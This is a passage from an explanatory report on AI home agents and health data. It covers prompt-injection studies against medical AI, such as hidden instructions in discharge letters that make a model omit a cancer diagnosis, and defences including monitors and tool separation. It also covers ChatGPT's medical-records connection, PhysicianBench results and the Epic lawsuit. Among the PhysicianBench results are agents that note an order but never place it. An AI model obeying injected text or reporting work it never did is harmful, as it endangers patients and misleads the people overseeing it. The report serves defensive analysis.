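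These were small, cheap models, so the researchers also tested the larger GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in October 2025. In the one scenario they tested, the injection promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. It worked in five of five runs each on GPT-5 and Gemini, and in four of five on Claude. With so few runs, even five out of five is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, and the result covers only one drug.

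Both tests altered the user's own message and did not use a hostile letter or invitation. In the test on larger models, malicious code in the browser changed the message before it reached the model. These were direct injections that carried the user's full authority. An attacker who controls the woman's browser could also rewrite the answer on her screen without manipulating the model. The 94.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hostile letter would succeed.

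*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) supports this distinction. In its tests of medical agents, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, direct injections generally worked better than indirect ones. Attempts to obtain unnecessary personal information were among the least successful. The models had more trouble recognising manipulated medical decisions, because a bad decision can look like reasonable medicine. They also had a critical weakness in cases where the patient had an allergy.

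The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of how much harm they do. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents 9,697 medical test items and grades the responses of 13 older open models from 0 to 4 for severity. Indirect injections produced a larger share of moderate failures than direct ones. Reducing the number of successful attacks did not always reduce the number of severe ones, so a defence could stop many attacks but miss those most likely to injure someone.

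In a study closer to the woman's situation, Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and asked Google's open model Gemma 3 to summarise the letters. In one test, they instructed the model to leave out the patient's disease. A normal summary of one letter named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated summary contained only general reassurance.

A second AI model then checked the summaries without seeing the letters. For one version of the attack, it flagged a problem in 2 of 50. Two doctors who checked a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diseases. A summary that leaves out the cancer reads normally to anyone who hasn't seen the letter, and the woman may ask for a summary because she doesn't want to read the letter. The agent should show her the original next to the summary, and her daughter or a nurse should check anything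 important against it.

### How newer models perform

The older success rates no longer describe the best models. The Systematic Survey cites tests in which more than 60% of indirect injections worked on leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower rates from a public competition. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

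The 41 scenarios included healthcare and home automation tools. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply showed no sign of it. In one example, an agent checking for urgent e-mails marked a critical one as read and left it out of its summary. If the woman's clinic had sent that e-mail, she would have had no reason to look for it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A stranger who writes to the woman's agent would know less. But the participants had only one turn to succeed, while a real attacker can keep sending messages for months.

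Models released since then have improved further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Protection can also depend on the software around the model. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent about 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged.

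OpenAI has reported similar progress. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the newer model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. This matters for home agents because GPT-6 Astra powers dots.

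The remaining 0.21% is still a problem if attacking is cheap. Suppose an attacker sends one hostile message to each of 100,000 households and the messages work as often as those in OpenAI's test. About 210 agents would obey. If the attacker instead sends 100 different messages to the woman, and each has an independent 0.21% chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.0021)^100 ≈ 0.19

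At the earlier failure rate of 3.77%, it would have been 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because the attacks in OpenAI's test may be stronger or weaker than real ones, and repeated attempts on one agent aren't independent. Someone watching for attacks might also block the sender long before the hundredth message.

When Anthropic released an earlier browser agent, it called a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. The newest models are probably good enough to handle the woman's shopping and ordinary mail, but they can't yet be trusted with unrestricted control over her records and emergency calls, because an attacker can try many times and one success could do serious harm.

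### Defences and what they cost

Some defences try to recognise hostile text. Hauke and colleagues cite detection rates of 60–80% for input filters, and up to 95% protection from more elaborate designs against known attacks. Both do worse against new attacks. A strict filter can also block legitimate mail, since an urgent letter from a clinic is full of instructions. If the filter had blocked the woman's notice of a changed appointment, it would have made her miss the appointment.

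Developers can label text that comes from outside and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. One defence in *MPIB* does this by telling the model to prioritise its system instructions over any documents it retrieves. Another first uses a second model to neutralise instructions in the documents. Labelling takes little effort and is worth doing, but it still depends on the model following that instruction.

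Developers can also monitor the model's internal state. Hauke and colleagues used a program that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. It caught the disease omission attack in 49 of 50 cases, compared with 2 of 50 for the answer check, and raised one false alarm in 50 clean cases. But when a different type of injection made Gemma recommend a particular blood pressure drug in all 50 cases, the program caught only 7. The method also requires access to the inside of the model, which someone who only subscribes to an assistant doesn't have.

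A stronger approach separates the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts. One model, which has no tools, reads the clinic's letter and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the clinic's name, the date and the time. A second model can use the tools but receives only the form. A hostile letter might still produce a wrong date, but it couldn't add a request to send out her medicines, because the form has no field for one.

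The calendar attack shows why the form needs fixed fields. Gemini's components were already separate, but the one that read the calendar could pass any text to the one that issued commands. Fixed fields would have stopped much of this, but they would also make the agent less flexible, since many useful letters don't fit a form. If the clinic asks the woman to bring someone who can drive her home, the acting model may never receive that request, so the agent should also show her the letter.

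Nassi and colleagues recommend stronger separation and several other measures. The agent could require the user's consent before starting a different tool once it has processed outside text. It could also work out what it would do with and without that text and, if the two plans differ, check with the user. This second check takes extra computing time and would interrupt the woman whenever a real letter changed her plans, as many letters are meant to do.

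The researchers estimated that combining these defenses would reduce every scenario to medium risk or lower, but they did not measure the effect. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful computers and months of preparation. This lowers the average likelihood score to 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" because it is below 1.2. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely", and opening the windows would again be a high risk.

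Yair's later success suggests that the estimate was optimistic. He got past Google's defences by trial and error from outside the system, and his account mentions no cluster of computers. This isn't a direct test of the estimate, however, because Google had not deployed exactly the same combination of measures.

Asking the user to confirm an action is the defence users notice most. It works best when ordinary software, rather than the language model, writes the question and displays it on a separate screen. The screen might show "Cancel heart scan, Tuesday 10:00?" and require the woman to press a button labelled with the same words. The notification attack worked because the model produced both the question and the surrounding conversation, so a bare "yes" could refer to either. A separate screen would remove that ambiguity, but it would be less convenient than speaking and useless to someone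 who can't see it.

Each extra approval request also makes the others less effective. If the agent asks the woman to approve 20 harmless actions a day, she will probably start approving requests without reading them. The agent should add events to her calendar without asking, and ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo.

### When the owner can't answer

Requiring a user's confirmation before calling an ambulance would leave an unconscious user without one. But if the agent treats silence as consent, an attacker could send a hostile message while the user is asleep, and the agent would act on it.

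The solution is to trigger emergency calls differently. The woman could agree in advance that the agent may call for help when her watch and camera indicate a collapse and she doesn't respond. The model that makes this decision should receive the sensor readings and any spoken reply, but no e-mails, invitations or notifications. A hostile letter then couldn't trigger the call, because its text would never reach the model.

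This rule would also stop a real warning from starting an automatic call. For example, her carer might text that she sounded confused on the phone and has now stopped answering, which could be the first sign of a stroke. The agent could still show the message to her daughter, or ask the woman if she is all right and check her sensors. The carer can also phone the ambulance service, which is usually better because the dispatcher can ask the carer questions.

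The advance permission should also specify what the agent may disclose and to whom. The dispatcher's number should come from a protected setting that no message can change. Then even an attacker who triggered a false call could not choose who received the user's data.

Outside text should not be able to turn off fall alerts either. A message that tells the agent to ignore them during maintenance could be more dangerous than one that triggers a false call, because nobody would notice it until the woman fell. Only she, or someone she has chosen, should be able to pause the alerts, and they should come back on automatically after a few hours.

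Confusion is harder to deal with than unconsciousness. A person with dementia, or with delirium from an infection, may clearly answer "yes" without understanding what she has agreed to. The agent can't reliably detect this from her voice, and treating every old person as confused would take choices away from those who can make them. Yair's trick was designed to work on people who weren't confused.

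A delay may be enough for actions that she can undo. The agent could hold the cancellation of a scan for a day and tell both the woman and her daughter about it. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users what the agent has done and letting them reverse it, which would help the daughter correct a mistake. But a delay is no use if the appointment is the next morning, so in that case the agent should ask the clinic to phone her.

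Nobody can take back a medical record after it has reached a stranger. The agent should therefore send records only to recipients the patient approved while she was well, such as her clinic and her daughter, and should need a second person's approval to add a new one. This will sometimes be a nuisance. If she sees a new specialist while her daughter is on a long flight and can't approve the request, the specialist may have to wait for the records or get them from her usual clinic.

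## Connecting medical records to ChatGPT

The woman's agent has to get her medicine list from her clinic before it can give it to an ambulance crew or a specialist. ChatGPT's connection to medical records shows how this can work. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

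### From the portal to the chat

OpenAI's launch partner, b.well, fetches the records. b.well (2026) says it connects to more than 2.2 million healthcare providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. OpenAI did not name b.well in its July announcement or its November privacy notice, so the arrangement may have changed. Another intermediary would follow much the same steps.

The network uses FHIR, the standard format and web interface through which medical record systems exchange data. FHIR divides a record into resources, such as an Observation for a test result or a MedicationRequest for a prescription. An app normally gets permission to fetch them through a method called SMART on FHIR, which builds on the system behind the "Sign in with Google" buttons on many websites. For the woman, it would work like this:

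1. She picks her clinic in ChatGPT, which opens the clinic's login page and passes on a list of the data the app wants.
2. She signs in. Her password goes to the clinic, and neither OpenAI nor b.well receives it.
3. The clinic's server shows her what the app has requested, and she agrees.
4. The server sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code that expires within minutes.
5. b.well exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to prove that it started the request, so a thief who copied the code from her browser could not normally use it.
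6. b.well sends the token with each request for data, and the clinic's server returns the records.
7. b.well processes the records and passes them to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's public descriptions don't specify who holds the tokens, but b.well presumably does, because it needs them to fetch the data.

The processing in the last step has 13 stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. b.well's software cleans, reconciles, standardises and summarises data from different providers. This should help when two clinics record the same medicine under different names. But if the software wrongly merges two prescriptions, ChatGPT will explain the incorrect medication list as if it were correct.

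Each token has scopes, which define what it can do. A typical scope is `patient/Observation.rs`. The first part limits the app to one patient, the second to test results and similar measurements, and the letters allow it to read and search. An app that adds entries needs the letter c, for "create". A broad scope such as `patient/*.rs` covers every type of data that the clinic makes available to the patient's apps. The clinic's server has to check the scope on every request, a kind of check that DJI's server failed to make for its vacuums.

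An access token usually lasts for an hour or less. The app may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens for months without another login. ChatGPT can send an update when new records arrive, which would hardly be possible if the woman had to log in every hour. OpenAI tells users to select "Reconnect" when the longer permission expires.

She can end the permission earlier by disconnecting the clinic in ChatGPT or, at many clinics, by removing the app in the portal. Revoking permission stops the app from fetching more data, although some servers still accept an access token until it expires. It does not delete the copies the app already has.

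### What a thief could do with each credential

The table shows what a thief could gain at each stage, based on how the standard method works. No one has reported these attacks against ChatGPT's health feature.

| Stolen credential | Who normally holds it | What the thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Portal password | The woman | Read her records, write to the clinic and connect new apps |
| One-time code | Her browser, for a few minutes | Usually nothing |
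| Access token | Presumably b.well | Fetch the data in its scopes until it expires |
| Refresh token | Presumably b.well | Get new access tokens for months, if the thief also has b.well's own credentials |
| ChatGPT login | The woman | Read her synced records, health chats and memories |

The portal password is the most valuable of these to someone targeting her in particular. A thief could use it to connect her records to the thief's own ChatGPT account and receive her new test results as they arrive. Jill DeGraff, b.well's head of regulatory affairs, explains in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that users attest that they are using their own credentials when they connect a portal. The attestation makes the rule clear to an honest daughter, but a thief will falsely agree to it. Changing the password afterwards may not cancel tokens the clinic has already issued, so the woman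 should also check the portal's list of connected apps.

A thief with the woman's ChatGPT login wouldn't need to contact the clinic to get her medical records. OpenAI offers a second login step and, since September, has let users review recent sign-ins, but she would have to know about both.

A criminal who wants many patients' data would do better to attack b.well or OpenAI than any one household. b.well plans to let people confirm their identity with biometrics and then find their records at several organisations. The woman would not have to remember a password for every clinic, but an impostor who passed one identity check might get her records from all of them. Organisations can also request records without the patient logging in, by claiming that they are treating the patient.

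### Where the copies remain

After the first sync, the clinic still has the original record and OpenAI has a copy. Under the January design, b.well also had a copy, which OpenAI promised in *What is ChatGPT Health?* to delete if the user disconnected. ChatGPT may also quote the data in conversations, and those conversations can create memories that affect later chats.

If the woman disconnects her clinic, OpenAI promises to delete the synced data from its systems within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already quoted stays in her chat history, and related memories stay too. To remove these, she would have to search her old chats for mentions of her health, delete those conversations and clear the memories, which is a lot to ask of someone who connected her records because she found them confusing.

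An agent can create more copies of health information. In October OpenAI began letting some owners exchange texts with their dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an outside company, Linq, sends and receives the messages, and the dot uses the same memory and connected apps as in ChatGPT. If a dot with access to health records texted the woman about a blood test, Linq would carry the message and her phone would store it. Deleting the synced records would presumably not remove the message from Linq or her phone.

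### How the promises changed in 2026

In January OpenAI presented ChatGPT Health as a separate space with its own memory. ChatGPT could bring facts from ordinary chats into the health space, but health information would never pass from there into ordinary chats. OpenAI changed this and two other important terms during the year.

| Date | Where ChatGPT can use the records | Permission for each use | Training on conversations that use them |
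|---|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Only in the separate health space | ChatGPT uses them when relevant | No |
| July 23 | In any chat | ChatGPT asks by default | No, whatever the user's settings |
| September 14 | In any chat | For new connections, ChatGPT asks only before sensitive actions | No |
| November 19 | In any chat | As in September | Possibly, depending on the user's settings |

OpenAI dropped the separate space because, among users with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that people ask about health in the middle of other things, such as when they want a recipe that suits an allergy. This is a good reason to make the records available more widely, but it also means that a diagnosis can now come up in a conversation about another subject, such as cooking.

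For people who connected their records after the September change, ChatGPT uses their data without asking each time unless they find the setting and change it. OpenAI's explanation was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this option. Some of them may have done so because they were tired of being asked.

OpenAI weakened its training promise in November. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) still rules out using the synced records to train its main models or target advertisements. But OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the records, and content derived from them, to help improve its models if the user's settings allow it. In July, OpenAI had excluded these conversations from both training and advertising. The November notice doesn't repeat the advertising promise for conversations, but that omission isn't evidence that OpenAI uses them for advertising.

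Suppose the woman asks for a soup recipe, and ChatGPT suggests one with less potassium because of her kidney disease. She didn't mention her kidneys or approve the use of her records, yet the conversation now contains her diagnosis and may become training material. Neither the September change nor the November change would have this effect alone. She can prevent it by turning off model improvement in ChatGPT's data controls, or by making ChatGPT ask before it uses her records.

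The same month, OpenAI extended the health feature to Android and desktop computers and added reminders about preventive care, according to Davis Austria's *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (2026).

### What outsiders have tested

Most public information about this connection's security comes from the companies that run it. OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further encryption for connected health data. It also conducts red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but doesn't give the results. b.well has a certificate from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security. Like DJI's certificates, the certificate doesn't prove that every request gets the right check.

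As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent security test of the records connection and no report of anyone stealing records through it. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because the feature became widely available in July and stolen tokens could go unnoticed for months. A useful independent test would check whether one patient's token can fetch another patient's records, whether a revoked token still works, and whether hostile instructions in a clinic letter can make ChatGPT send data elsewhere.

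Independent researchers have tested ChatGPT's medical advice, as in the Mount Sinai study of missed emergencies. At the July launch, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander said that the company's latest models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time. That figure and Mount Sinai's come from different tests, and neither shows whether connecting a patient's real records improves the advice.

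### Which laws apply after the data leaves the clinic

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on medical privacy, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't bind a consumer app that receives records at the patient's request, and OpenAI states that HIPAA doesn't apply to its consumer health product. The clinic must still protect its own copy of the records under HIPAA, but OpenAI's copy falls under other laws.

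The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces some of these. It can act against companies that deceive customers, so OpenAI risks FTC action if it breaks its promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also covers many health apps outside HIPAA. The rule applies to personal health records that can draw data from several sources and exist mainly for the individual's use, which seems to describe Health in ChatGPT.

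If an outsider obtains unsecured data from such a record, the company must tell the affected people without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If 500 or more people are affected, it must tell the FTC at the same time. A company's own disclosure also counts as a breach if the user didn't authorise it. The rule would help the woman find out about a theft, but it sets no detailed security standard and doesn't stop a company from using data in ways she has agreed to.

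Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health data outside HIPAA, and most of the act took effect in March 2024. A company needs consent to collect more data than its service requires, separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can demand that a company delete their data, and they can sue over violations. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information in its health feature may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

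The November training change may require the woman's consent under Washington law, because improving future models may not be necessary for explaining her blood test. The law defines consent as a clear, voluntary act, so a setting she never touched would be weak evidence of it. How a court would decide is uncertain.

DeGraff, whose employer benefits when people feel comfortable connecting their records, argues that state laws like Washington's give people far more control over an app's data than HIPAA gives them over a hospital's. This is often true of deletion, since patients usually can't make a hospital erase their records. But state laws differ, and people in states without such a law would depend mainly on the FTC and OpenAI's promises.

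European law protects health data whoever holds it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process this data, and people can have their data erased in many circumstances. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of its January launch, and has offered record connections only in the United States. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation will strengthen patients' electronic access to their records, but its main provisions don't apply until 2029 or later.

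### Whether the benefit is worth the exposure

One reason to connect records is that people already ask chatbots about their health. Alexander points out that the average American doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, and that patients often have to make sense of scattered information by themselves. If the woman asks whether a kidney result is bad, ChatGPT can give a better answer when it has her last five results. She could also arrive at her appointment with a short list of questions instead of a folder of printouts.

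Some doctors welcome the feature. Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use it as long as they show him the chat, according to *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026). Dale says that AI answers are less accurate when patients leave out context. Connected records should reduce that problem, and showing the doctor the chat gives him a chance to correct it.

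But an emergency usually begins with something new, which past records don't contain. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after a blood clot in the lungs. Winters alleges that ChatGPT called a new tenderness "not something dangerous", and asks the court to pause OpenAI's health products until independent auditors have examined them. Winters used an earlier version without connected records, so the case doesn't test the current feature. Records might have revealed a risk of clots, but they could not have included a symptom that no doctor had examined. Davis Austria also warns that suggestions can sound complete even when they are based on incomplete records.

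Privacy advocates object that patients give up legal protection and get only a company's promises in return. In January, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, warned that ChatGPT's terms could change at any time, in remarks carried by EPIC's *The Record* (2026). EPIC is unrelated to Epic, the medical records company. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fierce Healthcare that the separation between health data and memories from other conversations had to be "airtight".

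Geoghegan's statement that ChatGPT is bound only by its own promises was slightly too strong, because the FTC's powers and the state laws also apply. But the prediction that the terms would change was right. After six months, OpenAI ended the separation that concerned Crawford, and after ten it weakened the training promise. It announced both changes and gave users settings to limit their effects. Even so, the woman can't judge the connection by the terms she accepts on the first day.

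Connecting medical records to ChatGPT is probably worthwhile for a patient who has several conditions, sees different doctors and struggles to follow their letters. The case is weaker for a healthy person who wants meal ideas. The patient gets most of the benefit from asking about her records, while much of the risk comes from giving access to an agent that runs all day and can send data to strangers. She could connect her records to ChatGPT for her own questions, set it to ask permission every time, and keep them away from the agent that handles her mail.

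### Reading a record and changing it

ChatGPT's health connection can only read the clinic's records, so someone who stole its token could expose the woman's medical history but could not order a drug in her name.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin et al., 2026) tested agents that could also write to medical records. The researchers built 100 tasks from real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They gave each agent a test system containing a real patient's record, altered and with identifying details removed. The agents' 14 tools let them search the record through FHIR and create prescriptions, test orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A typical task took 27 tool calls.

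The researchers then checked whether the record contained the right entries. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% on a single attempt, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

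The scoring was strict. The tasks had 670 checkpoints in total, or 6.7 each on average, and an agent had to pass every checkpoint in a task. If each checkpoint were equally hard and independent of the others, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of tasks:

0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46

GPT-5.5 was therefore probably right at most steps. But one missing step can matter as much to a patient as several, for example if an agent chooses the right drug but omits the blood test needed to use it safely.

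If GPT-5.5 had the same 46% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed only about 10% of the tasks on all three attempts. It completed 28%, so it must have been reliable at some tasks and poor at others. A clinic could therefore allow an agent to write only where it has a long record of success.

About half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, and 19% involved carrying out an action. In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common action failure was that the agent wrote the correct action in its notes but never created the order. A home agent could similarly tell the woman that it has requested a repeat prescription when it has sent nothing. It should check the portal for the request before reporting success.

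PhysicianBench measures competence and includes no attackers, but the same tools would let a successful prompt injection do more harm. Besides leaking the patient's data, a hostile letter might add a false prescription or referral to her record, where other doctors would rely on it. The clinic can correct a false entry, unlike a leak, but only after someone notices it.

The read-only token also doesn't make the whole agent read-only. Since August, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, has been able to use websites where the user has signed in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. If the woman signs in to her clinic's portal there, the agent may have much the same access as a dot with her portal password, because a portal session has no scopes that separate reading from writing. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work always asks for confirmation before consequential actions and can't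 see her password, but neither measure limits what the open session allows.

OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, published in November, introduced agents that operate healthcare software for medical staff. If one of them handled messages from patients, an injection that had fooled the woman's agent could pass in an ordinary message to the clinic's agent, which would have far more power over her record. This is an inference from what the two products do. The clinic could reduce the risk by having staff approve every change that begins with a patient's message.

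### What an ambulance crew needs

Data minimisation means collecting and sharing only what a task requires. It limits the damage when another protection fails, because an attacker who breaks into an agent can steal only the data it holds.

Suppose the woman's full record goes back to 2012. The numbers below are invented, but the categories resemble those b.well can pass to an AI model, such as test results, doctors' notes, discharge summaries, care plans and insurance details.

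| Type of information | Entries in the full record | Entries for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and emergency contact | 2 | 2 |
| Medicines | 64 | 7 that she takes now |
| Allergies | 3 | 3 |
| Diagnoses | 41 | 5 that affect emergency care |
| Implanted devices, such as a pacemaker | 1 | 1 |
| Wishes about resuscitation | 1 | 1 |
| Test results and vital signs | 2,600 | 0 |
| Doctors' notes and letters | 190 | 0 |
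| Appointments and insurance | 230 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3,132** | **19** |

The crew needs about 0.6% of the entries. The hospital may want more later, but its doctors can request records from her clinic without going through her agent.

Software can do part of this selection. A FHIR request can be limited to active prescriptions, which would leave out the 57 old ones if the clinic has kept the list up to date. Diagnoses are harder to filter this way, because depression and a bleeding disorder can both be listed as "active". The crew must know about a bleeding disorder but rarely needs to know about depression. The woman and her doctor should choose those five entries together while she is well.

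Even a short medication list can reveal a diagnosis it doesn't include. If one of a patient's seven medicines is lithium, the ambulance crew will guess that she has bipolar disorder. The agent should still keep lithium on the list, because too much of it in the blood can cause confusion and unsteadiness, which a crew that didn't know she took it might mistake for a stroke.

Her wishes about resuscitation need special care because a false entry could be fatal. Crews in many places will act only on a valid signed form or an official equivalent, so the agent should tell them where to find the document and not just say that she doesn't want to be revived.

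The dispatcher needs less information than the crew does. To send an ambulance, the dispatcher has to know where the woman is, whether she is awake and breathing, and how the crew can get in. The agent could show the crew her medicine list on a kitchen screen when they arrive, which would keep it out of the dispatch centre's recordings. But the dispatcher needs to know immediately if she has taken too much of something or is having a severe allergic reaction.

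ChatGPT users can choose which categories of Apple Health data to share, but OpenAI describes no similar choice for a clinic's records, which can include anything the clinic has on file. Some clinics let patients remove categories on the consent page. Otherwise, the agent's developer has to limit access by storing the 19 entries separately and giving the part of the agent that handles emergencies access only to them. An attacker who fooled that part could then expose those entries but not the doctors' notes.

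A stored list goes out of date. If her cardiologist prescribed a blood thinner yesterday and the agent last updated the list a month ago, the crew might treat a head injury as less dangerous than it is. The agent should update the list whenever new records arrive and show the date of the last update at the top, so that the crew can tell whether to check the boxes in her medicine cupboard.

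## The Epic lawsuit over false claims of treatment

If an ambulance takes the woman to a hospital she has never visited, the doctors there can often get her records from her clinic within minutes, without using her password or contacting her agent. They use a record exchange network, through which American health organisations request each other's patient records. In January 2026 Epic, one of the country's largest makers of medical record software, accused a group of companies of taking nearly 300,000 records this way by falsely claiming to treat the patients.

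### How the networks answer a request

The lawsuit concerns two national arrangements, Carequality and TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement). Private organisations created Carequality, and Congress created TEFCA through the 21st Century Cures Act, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026). Both consist of contracts and technical rules that let thousands of separate record systems exchange data without a central store of records.

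A request works roughly like this:

1. The hospital's software sends the woman's name, date of birth, sex and address, with a code for the purpose of the request.
2. The network passes the request to organisations that may hold her records.
3. Her clinic's software looks for a patient who matches those details.
4. If it finds her, it returns a list of documents, and the hospital's software fetches the ones it wants.

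The code in the first step largely determines the response to a request. The privacy law HIPAA lets a provider share records for treatment without asking the patient. Participants must honour treatment requests automatically and in real time, according to *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, an analysis of the complaint in the newsletter Health API Guy. Nobody at the clinic has to read the request first, which is very useful when the clinic is closed and the patient can't speak.

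The clinic's software can check that the request came through a recognised member of the network, but not that the requester is treating the woman, because the purpose code is only the requester's statement.

### Who checks the requester

Carequality and TEFCA leave most of the checking to companies called implementers, which connect other organisations to the networks. Epic is an implementer, as is its competitor Health Gorilla, a health data company in Coral Gables, Florida. Contracts bind both the implementers and the customers they connect. An implementer is supposed to check that a new customer really treats patients and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Once the customer appears in the network's directory, other participants must release records to it for treatment.

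The woman's clinic therefore relies on the network, which relies on Health Gorilla, which relies partly on what its customer says about itself. That customer may be working for someone else. So the clinic sends her diagnoses to a company it has probably never heard of.

The US government gives healthcare providers a ten-digit number called a National Provider Identifier, but it says that issuing a number doesn't confirm that the holder has a licence. The numbers are also in a public directory, so an impostor can easily copy a real one.

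### What Epic and the health systems allege

On January 13, 2026, Epic filed suit in a federal court in California against Health Gorilla, several of its customers and some of the people behind them. Epic's co-plaintiffs are the health systems Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health and the health technology provider OCHIN. The claims include fraud, breach of contract and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* by The Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA for the government.

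Epic and the health systems say that the customers posed as healthcare providers, requested records supposedly for treatment, and marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. The alleged scheme did not depend on stolen passwords or faulty software. Epic's *What you put up with is what you stand for* quotes the complaint's description of how the customers hid it, through "fictitious websites, shell entities, and sham National Provider Identification (NPI) numbers". Epic also accuses them of adding junk data to patients' records to make it look as if they had provided care.

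The most detailed example is RavillaMed, which offers to manage chronic illnesses. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports the allegation that RavillaMed obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need 850 working days to see 17,000, but a company that monitors patients remotely can have far more patients than a doctor's office, so the volume alone proves little. The plaintiffs also say that RavillaMed sent back far fewer records than it took, and that those it sent contained no evidence of treatment by a clinician, which, if true, is much stronger evidence than the volume.

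The lawsuit also alleges that banned companies returned under new names. Carequality banned a firm called Integritort for a year in October 2024, after Epic complained that it was using records for purposes other than treatment. According to the lawsuit, a company called Mammoth began retrieving records through Health Gorilla that same month, and Healthcare Dive reports that Integritort's former chief executive had co-founded Mammoth. The claim that Mammoth was a way around the ban remains an allegation.

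### Health Gorilla's defence

Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, called the complaint "unfounded and wholly misleading" in a statement from Health Gorilla (2026). Watson also said that the company suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and that it began an investigation.

On the day of the suit, Health Gorilla accused Epic of limiting competition and restricting access to health data. Others have made similar accusations. The attorney general of Texas sued Epic in December 2025 over alleged monopoly control of medical records. Particle Health, a data company whose customers had included Integritort, brought an antitrust suit in 2024. In 2025, a judge dismissed five of Particle's nine claims but let three federal antitrust claims and one claim of interference with a contract continue, Healthcare Dive reported. The judge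 did not decide whether the remaining claims were true.

Epic and its fellow plaintiffs reply that "bad actors" make such accusations to discourage anyone from examining their requests. But the two disputes are largely separate, because Epic could be using privacy to hold back its rivals even if some of those rivals' customers lied about treating patients. Epic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its evidence carefully, especially because outsiders can't see most of the request logs.

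In February, Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the dispute was about how to run the networks and that the parties should have settled it through the process in their contracts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. RavillaMed, Mammoth and another defendant, LlamaLab, also sought dismissal. In April, all four repeated that Epic had skipped mandatory steps, MLex's *Health Gorilla, others push for dismissal of US case over health records* (2026) reported. This argument could end or delay the case without a ruling on whether the treatment claims were false.

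### An admission and a withdrawal

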